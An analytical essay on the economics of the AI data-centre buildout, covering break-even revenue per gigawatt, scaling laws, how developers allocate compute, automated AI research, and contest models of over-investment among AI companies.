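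The developers' ability to honour these contracts depends largely on their own customers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Few companies of this size have ever grown so fast, and such growth is hard to explain without strong demand for the product. Quarter-on-quarter growth did slow, from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company pays extra for chips at short notice when it expects to lose business without them, so the loss is also consistent with a real shortage of computing power.

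The same filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would need 13 years to cover them, even if it spent nothing on anything else. It can pay only if revenue keeps rising steeply, the payments stretch over many years or investors cover the difference. As Tunguz points out, OpenAI also pays for its commitments with investors' money rather than profits. Some of those investors are the cloud companies themselves. Both developers will also use part of the capacity to train new models rather than to serve users.

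Surveys of businesses that buy AI services give different results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Goldman cites a Dun & Bradstreet survey of 10,000 businesses in which 60 per cent reported a measurable return. The surveys asked different questions, and a company can report a return because it saved money on one project, even if its overall profit shows no visible change.

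A small number of companies use far more chips than the rest, which makes the flat 37 per cent less worrying than if every company counted equally in demand. By October 2026 about 75 of Google's customers had each used at least 10 trillion tokens in a year, up from 35 in April, while a typical firm in a survey might use almost none. Demand also comes from individual subscribers, many of whom have no operating profit to improve. But the number of large users is limited, and if most firms never find AI profitable, the cloud companies will struggle to keep finding new large users.

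### What a gigawatt has to earn

A rough calculation of the revenue a campus needs starts with a 1 GW site, where computing equipment costs $28 billion and buildings and power infrastructure cost $13 billion. It assumes that the owner writes off the equipment over either five or three years and everything else over twenty, with no resale value. It also assumes that the site draws its full 1 GW all year, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, at $0.08 each, and that investors and lenders require 8 per cent a year on the original $41 billion.

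| Annual cost, $ billion | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| Buildings and power infrastructure | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Electricity | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cost of capital | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 10.2 | 14.0 |

Electricity makes up only about 7 per cent of the five-year total, which helps explain why developers will pay high prices for power if it gets a site open sooner. The life of the chips affects the total far more. Assuming six years, as Google does for its servers, would lower the total to $9.3 billion.

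The calculation leaves out staff, maintenance, land and taxes, so the real figure should be higher. But charging 8 per cent on the full purchase price every year overstates the cost, because the owner recovers some of the money over time. Spreading the cost in equal annual payments, like a mortgage, gives about $9 billion if the chips last five years and $13 billion if they last three.

At the density of a new training campus, 1 GW supports about 420,000 GPUs, or 3.7 billion GPU-hours a year. The owner has to charge about $2.80 per GPU-hour if the chips last five years and $3.80 if they last three. These prices assume that customers pay for every hour. If they paid for only 70 per cent, the owner would have to charge about $4 even with chips that last five years.

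Few companies publish revenue per gigawatt, but some contracts give enough detail to estimate it. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW. That averages $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, which is well above break-even if the chips last five years and slightly below it if they last three. OpenAI itself earns less per gigawatt. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that it had used about 1.9 GW in 2025 and was earning more than $20 billion a year, or roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt. That would just about cover the cost of computing, with little left for staff and other expenses.

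Anthropic's April deal with Amazon gives a much lower figure. It covers "up to" 5 GW over ten years for $100 billion, which would be $2 billion per gigawatt a year if Anthropic had all 5 GW throughout. Amazon would lose heavily at that price unless its costs were far below those in the table. More probably, the capacity arrives gradually, up to a maximum of 5 GW. If it averaged 1 GW over the decade, the price would be $10 billion per gigawatt a year.

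The break-even revenue of $10.2 billion a year is a quarter of the $41 billion investment, which also gives a rule of thumb for a whole company: each dollar invested has to bring in about 25 cents of revenue a year. Alphabet invested $91.4 billion in 2025, so it needed about $23 billion of extra annual revenue. Google Cloud's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $15.5 billion higher than a year earlier, equivalent to $62 billion a year. That covers the 2025 investment and leaves about $39 billion towards the $50 billion needed for the roughly $200 billion Alphabet is spending in 2026, some of which was still to come. Gerut reports expected spending of $300 billion for 2027, which would require a further $75 billion a year. This comparison favours Google by counting software and hardware sales as income from data centres. It also counts against Google by requiring cloud revenue alone to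 cover the cost of machines that also serve Search.

### When cheaper computing fills the data centres

These estimates hold the price of computing steady, but the price of any given AI capability is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

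If each task needs a thirteenth as much chip time and customers want 20 times as many tasks, a cloud company needs about 54 per cent more chips. If they want only five times as many, more than 60 per cent of its chips are idle. Economists call the increase in use a rebound. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile for many more purposes.

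AI in 2026 seems closer to Jevons's coal than to a glut, though growth in token use alone doesn't show this. According to *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), customers using Google's models through its programming interface went from 10 billion to 16 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply use about 6.6 times, only half the increase needed to offset a 13-fold gain in efficiency. Google might have needed fewer chips if customers had been content with the previous year's capabilities. But they moved to more capable models and gave them longer jobs, which take more chip time. St. Amant and colleagues also report that models spend longer reasoning about each request, and that users increasingly attach entire collections of code.

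Revenue equals price multiplied by use, so it can rise while prices fall only if use grows faster than prices shrink. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's revenue from products built on its generative AI models was nearly nine times what it had been a year earlier. That growth began from a small base, however, and the next fall in price may not attract as much new use.

Companies can also improve efficiency much faster than they can build a data centre. St. Amant and colleagues studied one peak hour of real traffic in one region and separated short requests from medium and long ones. When the requests were mixed, the long ones occupied memory and held up the short ones. Once they were separated, the machines handling short requests could work on 14 times as many at once as those handling long requests, and the whole workload needed about half as many GPUs. A company with customers waiting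 can sell the use of the freed chips straight away, but one that had just finished a campus to meet the old requirement could be left with half of it idle.

The rebound effect can fail even when prices keep falling. A firm has only so many invoices to process, however cheap processing becomes. Other firms can't use more AI until they reorganise their records, and in the Dun & Bradstreet survey only 5 per cent said their data were fully ready. In such cases, cheaper computing saves the customer money and lowers the cloud company's sales.

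Why prices fall also matters to the owner of an existing campus. Better software lets old chips do more work, so the owner can charge less per task and still earn as much per hour. Better chips, however, give newer sites an advantage that older ones cannot copy. If newer chips make machines meant to last five years unprofitable after three, the campus needs $14 billion a year instead of $10 billion, while competition is pushing its prices down.

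Waiting customers therefore explain much of what Google, Microsoft and Amazon are building, but they explain Meta's spending poorly, since Meta has built mainly for its own services. In April 2026, when Meta raised its spending forecast, an analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg what signs would show that the investment was on course to pay off. Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question" and said he was watching whether Meta was on track to build leading models and products.

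## The belief that more computing power makes better models

A company that expects extra chips to give it a better model has a reason to buy more than its customers need. Many people who run AI companies hold the scaling hypothesis, the belief that adding compute will keep producing more capable and more valuable models. This belief would explain Zuckerberg's answer, and why Pichai put Google's own researchers ahead of waiting customers.

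Data centres take so long to build that developers who hold this belief start construction well before they need the capacity. A developer that wants to train a much larger model in 2029 may have to commit the money in 2026, when nobody can test that model. Managers have to rely on a forecast, which they can get from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's error and its size, training data and training compute.

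### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage they call pretraining. They measure its error as loss, which is −ln p for a token when the model gives the correct token a probability p. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen. A model with a loss of 1.94 has a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7, which means it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

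In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added compute. If C is the compute, and the developer divides it well between a bigger model and more text, then approximately:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (multiplying it by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89), and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent. These gains are small for the money, but they were regular enough for developers to plan around. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted that model's final loss from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

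Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a more detailed formula. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can make the model larger only by training it on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text.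 It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the training text.

If a developer starts from Chinchilla and enlarges the model and the text equally, the formula gives these results:

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's (about 6 × 10^23 operations) | 1.94 | 6.9 |
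| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Several of the researchers who found these regularities went on to control large budgets. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with them, helped found Anthropic, and Amodei became its chief executive. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing that intelligence. He published OpenAI's loss figures with this argument even though they help competitors, so the essay is better evidence of what he believes than a remark to investors would be.

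### Compute after pretraining

OpenAI's models improved greatly from 2023 to late 2025, while their loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

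Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results. A model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic check marks each attempt. Most of the compute goes into producing the attempts, including the failed ones, and chips do this inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning achieves perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining.

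Compute can also improve a model's performance after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and checks its work, and it often does better if it can work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents solved harder tasks when AISI raised the limits on compute in its tests. Someone who believes in scaling therefore has a reason to want more chips for inference as well as for training.

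Developers also use existing models to write problems, solutions and practice conversations, then discard the poor ones and train the next model on the rest. This synthetic data partly makes up for the limited supply of good human writing, but generating it takes more compute.

These methods seem to have worked. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Developers were also buying far more chips in those years, so the timing does not prove that the new methods caused the faster progress.

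### How long a campus needs for one training run

People often assume that a giant data centre is for training a giant model. At Van Nieuwerburgh's density a 1 GW campus holds about 420,000 GPUs. Nvidia rates the chips in those racks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second each for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If real training achieves 40 per cent of that, each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations works out as follows:

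- 420,000 × 10^15 is 4.2 × 10^20 operations a second.
- 10^26 ÷ (4.2 × 10^20) is about 238,000 seconds, or 2.8 days.

The campus could complete more than 130 such runs in a year. The 36 GW of data-centre capacity under construction in America in March 2026 could together finish one about every two hours. Even if the chips achieved only 5 per cent of their peak speed, a single campus would finish a run in 22 days.

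Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that some models had used considerably less than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

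There may be exceptions. Replying to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10^26 operations, and he guesses that its next big one will take about 1.5 × 10^27, which would occupy the campus for six weeks. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take two weeks on the same campus.

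A developer making plans in 2025 could reasonably have expected much larger training runs by 2027. By Epoch AI's estimate, training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years of such growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would lead to a run of 1.25 × 10^28 operations, which would use the whole campus for 344 days. Forecasts like this may explain the size of some sites under construction in 2026. But Anthropic already knew how little compute its models needed when it signed its 2026 contracts, so it must have wanted most of the capacity for something else.

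### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only around a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using figures the companies disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, though all three companies' figures have wide margins of error.

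Estimates of how developers divide computing power between research and customers vary more. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) collects several, including limits he derives from Anthropic's registration statement, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public.

| Use of compute | Period | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research and development | 2024 | about 75% |
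| OpenAI: research and development | 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic: research and development | 2025 | about 60% |
| Anthropic: everything except paying customers | 2025 | at least 62% |
| Anthropic: everything except paying customers | first half of 2026 | at least 73% |

The last two rows include free users and the company's own use of Claude, so research alone took less. They are still some of the best evidence that developers act on the scaling hypothesis. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's subscribers were complaining about usage limits, yet paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending. The filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so Anthropic could have moved chips from research to subscribers, but it evidently expected more from the research.

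The share of OpenAI's computing power used for research fell as the total rose. The company had about 0.6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The computing power it used for research probably still grew a great deal, but the amount used for inference grew faster.

Research by the leading developers also uses a limited share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the number operating worldwide at between 12 and 16 million, depending on how long new chips took to install. If all five devoted 60 per cent of their compute to research,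 their research would use between 23 and 31 per cent of the world's total. The figures for Google and Meta are particularly uncertain, because outsiders can't see how those companies divide chips between their AI laboratories and other uses.

### Better algorithms and the experiments behind them

Critics of the buildout can draw a good argument from Kaplan's disclosure. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, meaning model designs and training methods. If a developer can get a stronger model from the same chips, it may not need new ones.

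Algorithms have improved fast. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), matching the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took one seven-hundredth as much compute in 2026 as it did originally, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models by their capabilities instead of their loss and found an improvement of about six times a year. At that rate, a developer that kept the same chips for two years could then train a model as good as one that would have needed 36 times as much compute at the start.

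Developers keep building data centres even as algorithms become more efficient, partly because gains from better algorithms and more chips multiply. A company with six times the efficiency and five times the chips has 30 times the effective compute. Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better algorithms, and small experiments can mislead them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token. In the paper's invented figures, the design improves efficiency by only 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A laboratory that could only do the smaller run might well abandon the idea.

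Efficient algorithms therefore weaken the case for one enormous training cluster more than the case for a large supply of compute. They also make it harder to justify a specific amount of compute, because a developer can calculate what a final training run needs, but nobody knows how many experiments it will take to find the next good idea.

### Automated researchers and superintelligence

Some developers also want compute because they hope that AI systems will take over AI research and go on to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost everything. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was beginning to aim at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That October he announced internal goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", and a true automated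 AI researcher by March 2028. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating "a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", but warns that full automation could make AI harder to control.

Grand aims help companies recruit researchers and raise money, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. Anthropic's registration statement is stronger evidence, as securities filings generally are. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company says in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires overall progress to reach twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic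 has already met it.

Automated research needs a great deal of compute because every working copy of a model occupies chips. A company with a capable enough model could add a thousand copies instead of hiring a thousand more researchers, but it would need the hardware to run them. An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 gives a rough idea of the cost. AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent per hour.

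At $2.80 per GPU-hour, the break-even price for a new campus, $22.50 pays for about eight GPUs for an hour. A 1 GW campus could therefore keep about 50,000 such agents working day and night. The real number could be far smaller, since the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and experiments on those would need many more chips per agent. The scenario *AI 2027* projected that a leading company would use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run its automated researchers. In its *Compute Forecast*, experiments and training data take much more.

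A simple model shows why faster researchers would want more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, human or artificial, and E is compute for research:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times (10^0.55), because the extra researchers spend much of their time waiting for results. The benefit of one more chip also rises 3.5-fold, and returns to its old level only when the company has ten times as many chips. A laboratory that succeeds in automating research therefore has a stronger reason to buy compute than one that fails. The exponents are guesses, and the gain from extra labour would be smaller if experiments were harder to replace with thinking.

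Tadepalli applies this to a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once he allows for the growth in research compute. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar point about an earlier period, estimating that AI had made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 15 to 20 per cent faster, partly because experiments still needed compute.

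Some people expect the process eventually to sustain itself, with each model improving the next even if nobody adds chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this. They measure each link in the chain by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if:

a + (b × c) > 1

In this formula, a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of AI capabilities on that discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. According to a calculation from the available data, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to keep progress from slowing without more people or compute. A rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 per cent, though it appears to be growing. While the effect is below the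 threshold, developers have to keep adding people or compute to avoid a slowdown, which gives anyone counting on rapid progress another reason to build data centres.

### Diminishing returns and the route to profit

The scaling laws predict diminishing returns. In the Chinchilla formula, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07. The next lowers it by only 0.05 and takes ten times as many additional operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown before 2030 as plausible, along with steady progress and a sharp acceleration. It mentions data and energy shortages as possible causes of a slowdown.

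Believers in scaling can answer that a small technical gain may be worth a lot to customers. If an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.5 per cent, it finishes in 61 per cent. Believers can also point to Anthropic's report that the length of software task models complete reliably has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously, with no sign of slowing.

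That steady progress is less reassuring because developers multiplied their compute over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, in which steady progress requires exponential growth in spending. A developer who wants the progress to continue then has to build more, but can do so only while it can afford to, and ten times Alphabet's 2026 budget would be about $2 trillion a year.

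A lower loss may not produce a more capable model. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on other measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the loss curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

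A model with a lower loss can still fail commercially, as GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI released it in early 2025 as its largest model yet. Radar Digital reports that it had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with o3's 149. It was also very expensive to run. Within months OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers, explaining that the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

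Even a popular model may not earn back the cost of the research behind it. Most of the research budget goes on finding out what works, and a competitor can learn much of that from publications, rumours or the model's own answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Denain and Wu think such copying could explain why MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute for final training runs, though Z.ai's lower share doesn't fit the pattern. So a developer could be right that more compute makes better models and still lose money if a rival sells something nearly as good a few months later.

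## Competition between the companies

Competition can make it sensible for a company to build more data centres than it expects to need. If the company runs short of computing power while a rival has chips to spare, customers can leave, and some of them won't come back. A company with no rivals would lose less from a shortage, because its customers would have to wait and it would earn roughly the same money a little later.

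### The cost of building too little

Suppose a company has to decide today whether to build a campus that it may or may not need in three years. Let C be its loss if it builds the campus and doesn't need it, L its loss if it needs the campus and hasn't built it, and p the chance that it will need it. On average, building costs (1 − p) × C and not building costs p × L. Building is the better choice when:

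p > C / (C + L)

If the owner of a surplus 1 GW campus could recover only the $11 billion spent on the building, out of a total of $41 billion, C would be $30 billion. L is much harder to estimate. If running short cost the company $300 billion in lost customers and market value, the threshold would be 30/330, or 9 per cent, so the company should build even if it thought there was a 90 per cent chance of never needing the campus. Without rivals, running short might only delay some profit. If the delay cost $20 billion, the threshold would be 60 per cent.

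The same reasoning applies to each further campus. Suppose a company thinks it is equally likely to need any number of campuses from zero to ten. If being one campus short costs as much as having one too many, it should build five. If being short costs ten times as much, it should build nine. On average, about four of the nine would be unneeded, but the decision would still have been right. Idle halls are therefore a normal result of this kind of insurance, though they are evidence against a company having built for waiting customers.

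Outsiders can't measure L directly, but they can estimate how fast an AI developer loses customers when it stops releasing new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch to another AI model by changing a single setting. The typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. The paper estimates that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 per cent of its share in a year.

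OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, but frontier models used for translation still kept their share among them. A lead gained from a new release is also temporary, halving in roughly 12 to 17 months. A developer that falls behind can therefore lose customers quickly and win them back by catching up, which makes a short delay much less harmful than a long one. A shortage of chips tends to cause a long delay, because a new campus takes years to build.

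Fitzgerald quotes Andy Jassy telling investors in October 2026 that customers who invest in AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary computing, storage and networking. If so, a cloud company that loses a customer because it has no AI chips available may lose those other sales as well as the AI sales.

### What executives have said about under-investing

Pichai's warning in 2024 that under-investing was a "dramatically greater" risk amounted to a claim that L is much larger than C. According to Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street*, executives also argued at the time that they would find other good uses for any surplus data centres and servers, which would make C small.

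In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. In October he told analysts that Meta should "aggressively" front-load building capacity to prepare for the most optimistic cases. He said that if superintelligence took longer to arrive, Meta's existing business could use the extra compute. At worst, he said, the company would slow its building for a while until its needs caught up with its capacity.

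A year later Alphabet was still making the argument. In October 2026 Ruth Porat, its president and chief investment officer, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). But she justified the spending mainly by pointing to existing customers. When her interviewer raised an analyst's prediction of massive capital destruction, she replied that it was illogical to think a company with more demand than it could serve would earn no return. With customers already waiting, p is close to 1 for the next campus, so Alphabet hardly needs a large L to justify building it.

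Zuckerberg, by contrast, has become more open about the uncertainty. On a podcast in October 2026, he recalled that Meta had been about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion, he wasn't sure which, before it knew whether its AI products would succeed (Dina 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). He had asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. Wang could offer only his intuition that the team was heading in the right direction, according to a Chinese-language report (凤凰网 2026, *扎克伯格承认豪赌AI没底*). Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had repeatedly warned them that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

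Warnings from Li, Meta's finance chief, suggest that C was not small. Surplus chips may have other uses, but she evidently didn't expect those uses to cover their cost. The admission that nobody knew whether the plan would work deserves some weight because it is awkward for Zuckerberg. But the podcast came out on the day Meta released a long-awaited model, when a story about a frightening gamble would have made the result look more impressive. Nine days later, Zuckerberg told investors that the investments were paying off.

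### A contest for a fixed prize

The regret calculation takes the losses as given, but one company's loss is often another's gain. If Google loses a customer to Microsoft, Microsoft gains a sale and the customer still gets the service. Economists use contest models to work out how much companies spend when they are mostly trying to take something from each other.

In the simplest version, n equal firms compete for a prize worth V. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and no firm gets its money back. If one firm spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is:

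V × x/(x + Y) − x

The firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when:

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Because the firms are equal, they all spend the same amount. Y is therefore (n − 1)x and x + Y is nx. Substituting these gives the spending of each firm:

x = (n − 1)V/n²

For a prize of $1 trillion, the formula gives these results:

| | Two firms | Five firms |
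|---|---|---|
| Each firm spends | $250 billion | $160 billion |
| All firms spend | $500 billion | $800 billion |
| Each firm's chance of winning | 50% | 20% |
| Each firm's expected profit | $250 billion | $40 billion |

In this model, each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but total spending rises and uses up more of the prize. If five firms compete for $1 trillion, each spends $160 billion, so the winner gains $840 billion and the other four lose $160 billion each. A single firm could take the whole prize for a token payment, so rivalry causes all the spending.

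Some people think the real contest is harsher, and that the winner might be the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than the average human at most cognitive tasks. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri model the race to AGI as an innovation contest with a winner-takes-all prize. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill* describes a race in which anyone who spends slowly and cautiously may as well not spend at all. That requires a contest in which the biggest spender has much better than proportionate odds. In the simple contest, a firm that spent $80 billion against four rivals spending $160 billion each would still have an 11 per cent chance of winning. If each firm's odds instead depend on its spending raised to the power of 1.25, five firms spend the entire trillion between them and expect no profit.

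In all these versions, spending affects only who wins the prize, not its size. But the losers would still own chips they could use to answer customers' questions, and research by several companies may advance the technology faster than research by one. A model can show whether companies build too much only if it includes both these benefits and the cost of the race.

### Estimates of over-investment

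*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) makes this comparison for the AI boom. The paper appeared in a series from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which coordinates the world's central banks, but the views are the author's own. In the paper's model, companies compete for a few dominant positions. A company that commits money early gains a head start, so it has a reason to commit before it knows how productive the technology will be. Companies fund their investment partly with debt and through deals with one another. Their equipment is specialised, so a company that fails has to sell its chips when few others want them.

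He chose the model's parameters to fit company accounts and disclosed deals. In a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, so a third of the spending is excessive. If this applied to the roughly $800 billion that the hyperscalers are spending in 2026, about $530 billion would be worthwhile and $270 billion excessive. Where demand is less elastic, the multiple rises to around three, and only about $270 billion of the $800 billion would be worthwhile.

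Demand is elastic when customers buy much more as the price falls. If demand is not elastic, another data centre mostly lowers the price of existing computing and adds little that people want. A company may still want to build one because it can take sales from its rivals. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether cheaper computing keeps increasing AI use.

The BIS used the same contest model in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. The report compares scenarios in which the companies commit between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion of AI capex over 2025–2030. It measures the sector's net surplus as revenue minus capex and debt service. In one scenario AI delivers the full expected revenue, and in the other productivity is half as high and some financing collapses. The surplus shrinks as competition drives up spending, and in adverse conditions it could turn negative. The measure leaves out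 any benefit to users beyond what they pay, so users could gain a great deal even if the companies lost money.

These results do not prove that rivalry motivates the companies, because the model assumes that they are in a contest. Fitting it to real accounts makes only its spending realistic. The BIS report says only that the belief that there will be a few eventual winners "may" partly drive the race. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, says without this qualification that the belief drives the hyperscalers' simultaneous bets.

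The assumption that a few winners will last is also open to doubt. Three developers received most of the revenue on OpenRouter, which is consistent with a contest for dominant positions, but individual models lost their lead within months. Developers have less to gain from being first if they must compete for the lead again the next year.

### Why another model finds too little investment

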